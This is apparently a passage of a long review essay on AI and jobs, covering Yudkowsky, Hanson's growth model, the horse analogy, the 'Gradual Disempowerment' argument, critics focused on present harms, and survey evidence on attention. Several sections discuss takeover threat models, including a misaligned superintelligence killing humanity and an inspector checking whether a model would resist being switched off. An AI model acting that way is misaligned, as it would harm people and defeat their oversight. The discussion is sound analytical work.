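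The example works because people eat hot dogs with buns, so cheaper hot dogs raise the demand for buns. Arbital's *A quick econ FAQ for AI/ML folks concerned about technological unemployment* (2017) uses the same example to illustrate the long move out of farming, which Autor also cited against the lump of labour fallacy. The FAQ concedes that further advances in AI may well leave more people permanently out of work, but it blames obstacles such as licensing rules and housing costs more than any shortage of things worth doing.

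Yudkowsky saw the recovery without hiring as a break with earlier recessions. He thought automation was an unlikely cause because it had been going on for centuries and had not advanced suddenly in 2008. He also thought there was still work for people to do, since plenty of households would hire a cook or a maid if they could afford one. Germany had about twice as many robots per head as the United States, yet its unemployment fell from 11 to 5 percent between 2006 and 2012, after labour market reforms. He considered AI an even less likely cause than automation in general, because spreadsheets and online shops had changed far more jobs than anything programmers would call AI.

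He argued that something had broken the "engine of reemployment". He listed about ten possible causes, including monetary policy, employers' fear of lawsuits and benefits that shrink so fast that poor families keep little of a raise, and he admitted that they could not all be important.

One reader objected in the comments that a steady cause can have sudden effects, since firms may keep workers they no longer need until a recession forces them to cut. The reader also pointed out that some of the causes Yudkowsky himself suspected were old, such as New York's taxi medallions, which date from 1937. These are fair points, but later events mostly favour Yudkowsky. By 2018 official American unemployment was at historic lows, according to Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018), though its author worried more about people who had stopped looking for work. Machines had kept improving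 throughout, so they are a poor explanation for the years without hiring.

### Fifty years of trouble

In the hot dog economy, workers move to the bun factory at once. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, replied that the move took more than fifty years in Britain, where Industrial Revolution machinery came into use in the 1770s or 1780s but workers did not see big wage gains until the 1840s. He added that governments now pay more benefits and make hiring more expensive, so displaced workers may drop out of the labour force instead of taking worse jobs, as their ancestors would have done.

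Yudkowsky had already listed the cost of hiring as a possible cause. Against the point about wages, he quoted a reader who thought that steam-powered machinery had spread only piecemeal until the 1830s and 1840s, in which case it can't explain decades of stagnant pay across the country. The evidence that machinery held down wages is stronger for particular trades. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) notes that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even though cotton textiles became one of Britain's largest industries. Any later recovery came too late for some of those weavers.

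The journalist Kevin Drum rejected the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in his Mother Jones article *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution*, which quotes Cowen's reply at length. Drum argued that the new machines would do mental as well as manual work, so a machine able to do anything a person can do would create more jobs only for other machines. He expected no recovery after fifty years of trouble, because by then hardly any human work would still matter. He wanted people to start thinking about how to divide up goods that nobody had worked to make.

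In a longer article, Drum explained why nobody would see this coming. According to a summary, *Kevin Drum’s Article about AI and Technology*, he described a process of repeated doubling that shows almost no progress after 70 years and is complete 15 years later. That would answer Yudkowsky's point that automation was nothing new. Yudkowsky accepted that Drum might be right about the future, but called it a prediction of things not yet seen. He had written in the Anti-FAQ that "the future cannot be a cause of the past."

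### Hanson's model and the horses

For the long run, Yudkowsky referred his questioner to the economist Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which models the economy as a range of jobs, each worth more when the others are done well. In the model, computers start with the few jobs where they have the biggest advantage. While they do only those, they make human work more valuable and wages rise. As computers get cheaper they take more jobs, and eventually a person can't earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same work.

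His simplest version gives the rate of economic growth as

*g* = (*a* + *αh* + *γp*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

where *a* is the growth of general technology, *h* is population growth and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* measure how much labour, ordinary capital and computers contribute to output. Hanson set *a* at 1 percent and *h* at 1.5 percent, and had computer prices halve every two years, which makes *p* about 35 percent. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02, the economy grows by 4.3 percent a year. Once machines can stand in for workers, labour's 0.25 moves over to computers, so *α* becomes 0 and *γ* becomes 0.27. Growth jumps to 45 percent, because more than a quarter of what goes into production is now getting cheaper as fast as computers do.

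Wages then fall as fast as computer prices. Someone paid $20 an hour when the change begins would get $10 after two years and $2.50 after six, which is less than a person needs to live on. Over the same six years, the income of someone who owned a fixed share of the economy would grow about fifteenfold. In Hanson's scenario, humans can therefore become very rich, provided they own assets.

He also tried a version in which customers insist that people provide some services, so how workers fare depends on whether rich people still want human service. If human labour keeps a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages keep rising with output.

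Economists have often made the same argument with horses. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* (2015), by Brynjolfsson and McAfee, traces it to the Nobel laureate Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared the future of human labour with what had happened to horses. The number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, despite the railway and the telegraph. After the car and the tractor arrived, the number fell to three million by 1960. A passage in Slate Star Codex's essay explains why wage cuts could not keep the horses employed. There was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage no longer paid for the horse's feed.

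Leontief's comparison of workers to horses was badly timed. American unemployment had passed 10 percent in 1982 after rising from one business cycle to the next, but it has generally stayed far below that level since, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. *what about the horses* describes a deeper weakness in the comparison. Engines beat horses by roughly the same huge margin at everything horses did, so no task was left at which a horse was relatively good. Horses also couldn't use the machines that replaced them, whereas people become more productive with better tools.

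Brynjolfsson and McAfee doubted that endless human wants would save human jobs, because people's demand for transport kept growing while the demand for horses collapsed. They put more trust in people's desire for human company, as with Hanson's customers who want a real waiter. If that doesn't save jobs, people, unlike horses, can own shares, vote for a "robot dividend" and, as a last resort, revolt.

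Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known book on control concerns, also discusses job loss, in a section headed "Of horses and men". *Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises the section, which is about "multipolar" outcomes, where no single agent takes over the world. If cheap substitutes for people arrive quickly, with little regulation and secure property rights, wages fall to about the price of the substitute and all income goes to the owners of capital. Everyone else lives on charity or redistribution. The reading guide also remarks on how little space the book gives to multipolar outcomes.

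### The stage that Yudkowsky expected AI to skip

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's analysis was sound for a world in which AI rose gradually through the equivalent of IQ 70, 80 and 90 and took more jobs at each step, but he did not expect AI to develop that way. Asked whether AI would eventually produce mass unemployment, he gave "a moderately strong 'No'".

His reason was speed. Only a very capable general AI could take over most human work, and an AI that capable could also improve its own program. Past some threshold, each improvement would make the next one easier, until the AI was far more intelligent than any person. Businesses take years to adopt a new technology, but nothing comparable would slow an AI that was rewriting itself. It would therefore become superhuman before its less capable predecessors had time to push people out of the economy.

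After that, he thought, everything would depend on how people had designed the AI. If they had managed to make it care about them, they would live happily. If they had got the design wrong, it would kill them all because it had other uses for their atoms, even though it didn't hate them. Neither outcome involves mass unemployment. He compared asking about a superintelligence's effect on the labour market with asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between America and China.

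When a reader asked why he had written the piece, Yudkowsky said he wanted to dispel the idea that MIRI's job was to "look gravely concerned" about anything labelled AI risk, and to lure young economists into studying how much intelligence an AI gains from each round of self-improvement. He seems to have seen the jobs debate as a chance to recruit rather than as competition for MIRI's audience.

By late 2026, his conclusion has held up better than his reasoning. He did not expect AI to add much to lasting unemployment within 15 years, that is, by 2028, and so far it has not. According to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, unemployment has not spiked, and the data fit either ordinary technological change or the early stages of something worse. The main sign of trouble is weak hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI.

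But Yudkowsky also wrote that human programmers would not gradually improve general AI past the level of ordinary people, and something close to that gradual improvement has happened. Companies have released better and better models for years, and offices have used each of them. The models also can't be placed at a single point on an IQ scale, since one model can outdo specialists at some tasks and be unreliable at others. The gradual takeover of jobs that Hanson described looks more like the world of 2026, although he was no better at predicting dates. He cited a projection, which he called very uncertain, that the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025.

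A runaway improvement in AI could still happen, but it would start in an economy that already relies on AI for much of its office work, which is not the situation Yudkowsky described. He could treat job loss and loss of control as separate questions because he expected the stage between them to be too short to matter. That stage has now lasted several years, and people have to make decisions about both questions during it.

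### Losing control without a rebellion

A newer argument denies that the two questions were ever separate. It starts from the reasons why governments and companies serve people at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
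3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people's influence weakens in both respects.
4. Where firms or governments already gain by harming people, AI will help them do it more effectively.
5. The damage spreads, as when companies that have grown rich from AI lobby for weaker laws.
6. In the end people could lose so much influence that they can't secure even the basics of life, and could die out.

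People could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving misalignment in the usual sense would not be enough to prevent it.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Wages have made up about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for one another. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, which limits what a ruler can do to the population they come from.

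Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year in taxes, 80 billion from people's wages and spending and 20 billion from companies. It would lose most of its income in a general strike, so it has to keep workers reasonably content. If machines later do most of the work, the government might raise 10 billion from people and 90 billion from a few companies that run AI. It could then ignore a strike, but it would have to be careful not to annoy the companies. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens.

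Basic income and similar remedies would keep people fed and shops open, but people would then depend on the government for their income just as the government stopped needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because it repairs the economy by putting more strain on politics. They favour taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of important decisions, but only as stopgaps, since countries that hold AI back may lose out to others. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

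In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts connects the two questions more bluntly, calling unemployment the most visible part of a general loss of power. People get their way in the world by earning money, investing it, persuading others and taking part in politics, and she finds it implausible that AI could beat them at earning money but not at the rest. Her argument assumes that AI systems have aims of their own, an assumption Kulveit and colleagues don't need. She accepts that AI unemployment and AI extinction could each happen without the other.

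### Objections

The most common reply is that people will still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing because some humans would still own capital that earns a lot of money. Hanson makes the same point about owners, and it shows that humanity as a whole need not become poor. But *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants in the same passage that the owners would be a small fraction of people, so this reply offers little to the rest.

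In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, asked whether a peaceful loss of power would be so bad, since the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and few people now regret it. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landowners, but as a warning that starting out with great wealth doesn't keep anyone in charge. Both readings are fair. The landowners kept their comforts partly because the people who overtook them also wanted courts that protected property, and it is unclear whether an economy run by AI would need the same courts.

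Other critics think honest AI would prevent the problem. If each person had an AI that reliably served them, they could ask it where things were heading and vote accordingly. Kulveit answers that companies and governments will run most of the AI, and that both serve the public less faithfully than they appear to.

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity* that the story leaves out resistance. He points out that every feedback loop in it makes matters worse, and that society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. In the past, people have fought over new technologies and sometimes changed their course. The American state laws that reserve some teaching and medical decisions for humans are a small example of this today. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect it to weaken as AI makes police and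 surveillance more effective, so the disagreement is partly about whether people will act early enough.

The claim that governments neglect people they don't need is the easiest part to check against experience, and the evidence is mixed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them, probably because they vote and because younger workers expect to grow old. Alaska depends largely on oil, as a rentier state does, and its voters approved by two to one the fund that now pays residents a yearly dividend, worth $1,884 in 2014. Both cases suggest that votes can protect people whose work a government could do without. But Alaskans also belong to a country whose federal government depends on taxing wages, and pensioners live among workers who would object if the payments stopped. Neither case shows what would happen in the world that worries Kulveit and colleagues, where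 hardly anyone works.

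## The case that both debates drew attention from present harms

Several critics complained that forecasts of mass joblessness and of runaway AI both distracted from present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and worse conditions at work. They also faulted both kinds of forecast for what sociologists call technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. Anyone who believes this has little reason to ask who chose a machine or who profits from it.

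In *Automation and the Future of Work*, the historian Aaron Benanav (2019) describes billboards in San Francisco that carried the threat, during a campaign for a higher minimum wage, that touchscreens would replace fast-food workers if the law passed. Many fast-food workers in Europe already worked beside touchscreens, often for better pay than Americans got. The difference in pay must therefore come from things other than the touchscreens, such as employment law, unions and employers' decisions.

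### Who chooses the machines

Judy Wajcman, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, criticised both debates in *Automation* (2017), a review of recent books. She had attended many conferences on robots and the future of work, where engineers showed off their machines, economists estimated the damage to jobs, and a few futurists completed the panel.

She granted that Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted governments to spend on education and infrastructure. But in their account, she wrote, "the effects of technology are political but the causes are not". They proposed to help people cope with the machines but did not ask why companies built those machines in particular. She thought the reason was profit, and that it was producing "not less work but more worse jobs". Google, Amazon and Twitter relied on badly paid workers, hardly mentioned in the books on automation, to clean data, rate pages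 and filter out pornography. Many of these workers were recruited through websites and were not on the company payroll.

Care of the elderly illustrates Wajcman's point about choice. Engineers design care robots to make up for a shortage of carers, as if the shortage were inevitable. Wajcman suggested that the shortage might disappear if carers earned as much as programmers.

She was just as impatient with concerns about losing control of AI. She wrote that people should worry about the few corporations that own the computing power instead of dreading the singularity.

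Her charge is a little unfair to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, whose 2015 open letter had rejected the idea that people can only adapt. It fits most of the official reports better, since they recommended training and left the design of machines to companies.

Wajcman also thought the claims for AI were inflated. That part of her argument has held up poorly, but her point about ownership doesn't depend on it, and if anything, ownership matters more when the machines are capable.

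In *Will we work in twenty-first century capitalism?*, the economist Jamie Morgan (2019) explained how forecasts could make the future seem predetermined even though nobody defended determinism. He studied the literature on the "fourth industrial revolution", mostly produced by the World Economic Forum and consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte. Consultancies need striking themes to attract clients, and governments need numbers for their reports. Each side then cites the other, until a range of guesses looks like the range of possible futures. The public message becomes "the future is coming, so you better get used to it".

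Morgan's main example is the Made Smarter Review, a 2017 report for the British government led mainly by senior executives. In its best case, new technology would displace 295,000 jobs by about 2030 and create 470,000, a net gain of 175,000. The review called its findings reasonable partly because the same consultants had got similar results for other countries. Morgan thought this showed only that people who had read the same reports agreed with one another.

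Morgan thought the burden fell on workers. In his 2015 speech to British unions, Andy Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, gave society three options: relax, retrain or redistribute. The first two leave it to each worker to want fewer hours or learn a new trade. Morgan thought only the third began to treat the problem as one for society, and Haldane could not point his audience to any public forum for discussing it.

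Wajcman saw little evidence that mass unemployment was coming, while Morgan thought it might come and that passivity made it more likely. Morgan offers no direct evidence that forecasts made the public passive, and Delvaux and Yang both used such forecasts to demand radical measures. But parliaments and voters rejected those measures, and most governments settled on training, as Morgan's argument would predict.

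### Slow growth in place of fast machines

Benanav, whose essay grew into a 2020 book of the same title, agreed with the forecasters that too few employers were competing for workers, so pay stagnated and labour's share of national income fell. But he thought the cause was slow economic growth rather than a leap in technology.

He starts from the fact that employment in any industry grows at the rate of output growth minus the rate of growth in output per worker, or productivity. If a country makes 3 percent more cars each year and each worker makes 2 percent more, the industry needs about 1 percent more workers. If each worker makes 4 percent more, it needs 1 percent fewer. An industry can therefore lose jobs because productivity growth speeds up or because output growth slows down, and no one can tell which happened from the job losses alone.

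In France it was output. The table gives his figures for French manufacturing, as average growth per year.

| | 1950 to 1973 | 2001 to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 5.9 percent | 0.9 percent |
| Productivity | 5.2 percent | 2.7 percent |
| Employment | +0.7 percent | −1.7 percent |

(The last column is off by a tenth because of rounding.) Productivity grew about half as fast in the second period as in the first, whereas a robot revolution should have made it grow faster. Factories cut jobs because output had almost stopped growing.

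Benanav found the same slowdown across the world. Manufacturing output grew by 7.1 percent a year in the 1950s and 1960s, 3.0 percent between 1980 and 2007, and 1.6 percent from the 2008 crisis to 2014. He blames overcapacity. After the Second World War the United States shared its technology with Germany, Japan and other allies, whose factories were soon competing with American ones. More countries followed, and all of them sold into the same markets. Prices fell, then profits, then investment, which slowed output growth. No other industry replaced manufacturing as a source of growth. Workers moved into services, where productivity rises slowly, and had little power to bargain for higher pay.

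The evidence on robots fits this account well. German and Japanese firms used about 60 percent more industrial robots per manufacturing worker than American firms. Yet between 1970 and 2017 manufacturing's share of employment fell less in Germany, from 29 to 17 percent, than in the United States, where it fell from 22 to 8 percent. In a market that hardly grows, a firm with better machines takes customers from its rivals, so robots can protect jobs where they are installed and eliminate jobs elsewhere.

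Benanav expected weak labour demand to lead to underemployment, since most people can't afford to stay out of work and so take whatever job they can find. Underemployment is also a present harm, but he didn't accuse the forecasters of distracting anyone from it. He credited them with having "focused the world's attention" on weak demand for labour, and he preferred the left-wing ones to their critics. He disagreed with their remedy, a basic income, because it separates people's income from their work but leaves owners to invest wherever profits are highest, and he thought growth had stalled because they invest that way.

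Benanav's arithmetic can't prove that slow growth came first. If automation weakens demand, as Ford had argued, slow growth would be a result of automation. Benanav's best answer is that rapid automation should show up as rapid productivity growth somewhere. The forecasters expected the next wave of automation in services, but productivity in French services rose by only 0.6 percent a year.

Workers' Liberty's *Automation will not abolish work* (2021) objected that there are possibilities between permanent stagnation and total transformation. Firms may adopt new technology unevenly, destroying some jobs and creating others at different speeds. Benanav's position allows for this. He called technology a secondary cause, more dangerous in a slow economy because fewer new jobs replace the lost ones. His figures end before language models, so they can't show how large that secondary cause has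 become.

### From biased software to talk of extinction

In June 2016, shortly before she co-chaired the first AI Now symposium, Kate Crawford wrote in the New York Times that warnings from Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. Her article, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, called the warnings "a distraction from the very real problems" of AI already in use.

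Her most serious example in the New York Times (2016) article was software that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found it twice as likely to wrongly mark black defendants as high risk, and twice as likely to wrongly mark white defendants as low risk. The company kept its formula secret, so a judge could do little to find out how the software reached a score. Crawford ended by explaining why such cases got less attention than superintelligence, in lines that Boing Boing reprinted. She wrote that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom a future machine might well be the biggest threat, while for people who already faced bias, "the threats are here".

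That October, in *There is a blind spot in AI research* (2016), she and the law professor Ryan Calo argued that researchers should instead study each AI system in its social setting. They had helped organise the White House workshops and were struck by the lack of an agreed method for measuring how AI affects people over time. They asked whether software that predicts crime from old records sends more police to neighbourhoods that already have too many, and why wealthy investors have a right to an explanation of financial decisions while poor people who are refused a loan often get none.

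Crawford criticized the focus on concerns about controlling AI, but she did not dismiss the subject of work, which was one of AI Now's themes. Only some critics, such as Wajcman, argued that both debates drew attention from present harms. By 2023, critics largely counted jobs among the neglected problems. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) complained that Britain's coming summit on AI safety was neglecting "labor impacts", along with privacy, democracy and human rights, and warned that fear of superintelligence could divert resources from more certain problems.

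The charge had grown much louder that year, after the release of ChatGPT. In March, the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for an AI pause cited a paper on the dangers of language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded, they said that harms follow from the acts of people and corporations, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They also accused the letter's backers of "fearmongering and AI hype", as Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege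 that some of us don't have".

Others followed within months. In May the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned about AI, and the Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) replied that the real risks were "here now". A statement that month ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023) questioned that ranking in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography among the harms AI already causes in their Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*.

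Most of these critics based their argument on the limits of attention. Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made a stronger argument, which would hold even if officials had unlimited time. It argued that a government that believes AI will be all-powerful wants to own it before its rivals do, so it encourages investment and regulates the companies lightly, which makes extinction warnings good for business. The editorial added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

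The American privacy group EPIC (2024) accused the industry of trying to steer the discussion towards hypothetical existential risks, but reported that the focus was "now squarely on the present".

### Whether fear of the future gets in the way

The simplest reply is that nobody has to choose between present harms and extinction risk, but this holds only where the same work helps with both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that tackling today's problems could also help prevent extinction. For example, a rule that lets outsiders inspect AI systems would help a defendant challenge a secret risk score and help a researcher look for dangerous behaviour in a new model. But an inspector who can check hiring software for bias may not know how to tell whether a model would resist being switched off, so a regulator who can hire only one inspector would have to choose between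 the two skills.

*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replies to a Nature editorial that called fearful narratives about existential risk unconstructive. Such an editorial most needs to address what happens if it is wrong. Officials who spend too much time on a danger that never comes waste some money and neglect some victims. If they ignore a danger that does come, they may get no second chance. Probability matters too, because not every far-fetched danger deserves attention.

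Critics who dismissed advanced AI as science fiction have lost ground on the question of how likely it is. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points to a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Despite his own scepticism about the speed and scale of what comes next, Williams also says that a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, describing AI's progress up to 2026, has held up surprisingly well.

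But these were forecasts of what AI would be able to do. Forecasts of its effects on society, including mass unemployment, have been much less accurate so far. An AI system's medal in mathematics is also not evidence about who chooses the machines and who gains from them, which was Wajcman's question.

Critics also point out that the people warning loudest about AI are often the people building it, as Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* does with Sam Altman. The suspicion is reasonable, but a warning can be both self-serving and true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that executives may have selfish reasons to back a slowdown but still think that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left, by refusing to take AI seriously, has ceded the debate about it to the right,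 which would work against critics whose main concern was who gets to decide.

### Fast capabilities and slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan was among those who doubted in 2023 that AI posed an extinction risk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, he and Sayash Kapoor objected that utopian and dystopian visions of AI both treat it almost as a separate species. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but were still built and run by people.

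Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, go further in accepting AI's power. They call it transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still hold that the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations change. They chart attitudes to AI on two axes, based on how seriously people take its potential and how seriously they take these human and organisational bottlenecks.

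People who see the potential and ignore the bottlenecks are, in their terms, technological determinists. They include many heads of AI companies and, more surprisingly, some of the industry's strongest critics, who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress to keep society safe. The opposite group treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

On medicine, Kapoor and colleagues differ from both determinists and defenders of the existing system. A determinist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A defender of the existing system answers only that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years, but they also ask how to make them faster, for instance by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

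Kapoor and colleagues share Wajcman's objection to determinism, but they ask what slows technology down, while she asked who owns it, and this leads to different politics. They regret the resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. A taxi driver might see the same resistance as one of the few ways ordinary people get a say.

Their argument is stronger for benefits than for dangers. A hospital has to reorganise before AI improves its care, but a criminal can use a software flaw that AI has found without waiting for any institution. Williams notes that AI found thousands of such flaws in 2026. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences rather than relying on slow adoption for protection. Aligning AI with human intentions is only one of these defences, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected.

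## What the evidence says about competition for attention

The four views differ on two factual questions: whether attention to one AI risk reduces attention to another, and why concern about control rose when it did. If each rise in that concern had its own trigger, the jobs debate probably had little to do with them. Researchers have looked for answers in newspaper articles, surveys and official documents, and a risk can gain attention in one of these while losing it in another.

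### Thirty years of newspaper articles

The study closest to the question is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), whose data cover most of the jobs debate. Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They paid three online workers to read each paragraph and mark any hopes or fears it expressed, including the fears that AI would displace human jobs and that people would lose control of powerful systems. They then calculated, for each year, the share of AI articles with at least one paragraph expressing each fear.

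Fears about jobs and about losing control of AI both grew. In recent years the share of AI articles mentioning loss of control was more than three times its level in the 1980s. Negative views of AI's effect on work also rose sharply, while positive ones became less common. Fear of losing control kept growing as the jobs debate took off, whereas it should have stalled or fallen if stories about jobs had been pushing it out of the newspaper.

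The data are thin, though. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Because mentions were so rare, they counted a fear if just one of the three workers marked it. They tested this rule on fears about military uses of AI by checking the paragraphs themselves, and found that it was right 81 percent of the time. Requiring two workers to mark the fear removed every mistake but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases. If the same error rate applied to loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes.

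Mistakes spread evenly over the years would not produce a rise. But the study's definition of losing control included as an example the film *Ex Machina*, which reached American cinemas in 2015, so film coverage may account for some of the increase.

Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Fear of losing control rose there too, so the trend was probably not a quirk of one newspaper's editors. They did not repeat this check for jobs.

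### A growing total and a fixed pie

These figures are shares of total AI coverage, which rose steeply from late 2009. A hypothetical newspaper illustrates why that rise matters. In 2010 it publishes 20 articles on AI, of which four mention lost jobs, two mention loss of control, and none mention both. By 2016 the share mentioning lost jobs has doubled and the share mentioning loss of control has tripled.

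| | 2010 | 2016, if AI coverage stays the same | 2016, if AI coverage grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI articles | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Mention jobs | 4 (20 percent) | 8 (40 percent) | 40 (40 percent) |
| Mention control | 2 (10 percent) | 6 (30 percent) | 30 (30 percent) |
| Mention neither | 14 (70 percent) | 6 (30 percent) | 30 (30 percent) |

If a newspaper never prints more than 20 AI articles, every extra article on jobs or control replaces another article on AI. If the total grows to 100, coverage of jobs, control and other AI topics can all increase, displacing articles on subjects unrelated to AI. The New York Times was closer to the second case. A single article could also mention both fears, which weakens any competition between them.

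However, growth in coverage doesn't rule out crowding out. Suppose editors would have run 45 articles on control in 2016 if nobody had been writing about jobs. Then the jobs stories displaced 15 articles on control, even though coverage of control rose from two articles to 30. Nobody can count articles that were never written, so estimating their number takes a comparison between people who encountered a warning and similar people who didn't.

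### Extinction warnings and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) made such a comparison in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three survey experiments from 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in tone.

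The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms rose by 0.18 points. But in one result from the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale.

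Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the third and largest experiment, the drop disappeared. A small distracting effect is still possible, but the evidence for one is weak.

The participants answered in a single sitting after seeing a few headlines, whereas the jobs debate lasted seven years. They could also rate every danger as serious, while officials have to divide limited time among the dangers they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individual people but leaves open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention.

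Public records from 2023 offer rough evidence that warnings of extinction did not crowd out other concerns about AI. The warnings multiplied that spring, yet President Biden's order in October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, transparency and workers' rights. In August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the warnings than before, and well-known critics of the industry gained Twitter followers faster. The Bletchley summit is the main counterexample, because three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

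None of these records is strong evidence. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so money awarded in August may reflect what they thought in the winter. A public quarrel can also bring followers to both sides. Researchers tried to use a statistical model to separate the effect of extinction talk on Google searches from the effect of general interest in AI. A rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, the effect could have been zero. The model assumes that no unmeasured event influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year as eventful as 2023.

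The experiments and the 2023 records test whether talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, but not whether the jobs debate took attention from concerns about control. The answer could differ because most people who read about extinction in 2024 already knew that AI might eliminate jobs, while few people who read about the 47 percent estimate in 2013 had heard of misalignment. The jobs debate may have kept such an unfamiliar concern out of view more easily, or there may have been too little attention to that concern for the debate to displace.

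A simple experiment is missing. Researchers could show some people the 47 percent estimate, show others nothing, and ask both groups how much they worry about losing control of AI. Baobao Zhang's experiments came close by giving Americans news about automation, but the reported results concern welfare, trade and immigration. Hoes and Gilardi also had a group that read only about present harms, but they tested whether warnings about existential risk distract from present harms, not the reverse.

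### The finite pool of worry

Climate researchers have tested Herbert Simon's assumption that people have a limited capacity for worry, which they call the "finite pool of worry".

The pandemic was a severe test of whether concerns compete for attention. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and participants considered it a bigger threat than Covid. Because the study followed the same people, a change in who answered can't explain the result, as it could with two separate polls.

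Other researchers have found that online discussion of climate change and attention to news about it fell during the pandemic, and that worry about the climate drops during armed conflicts. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed. The findings may differ partly because studies measure different things, since people can stay just as worried about a problem while reading and talking about it less. For policy, the drop in reading and talking may matter more than whether people stay worried.

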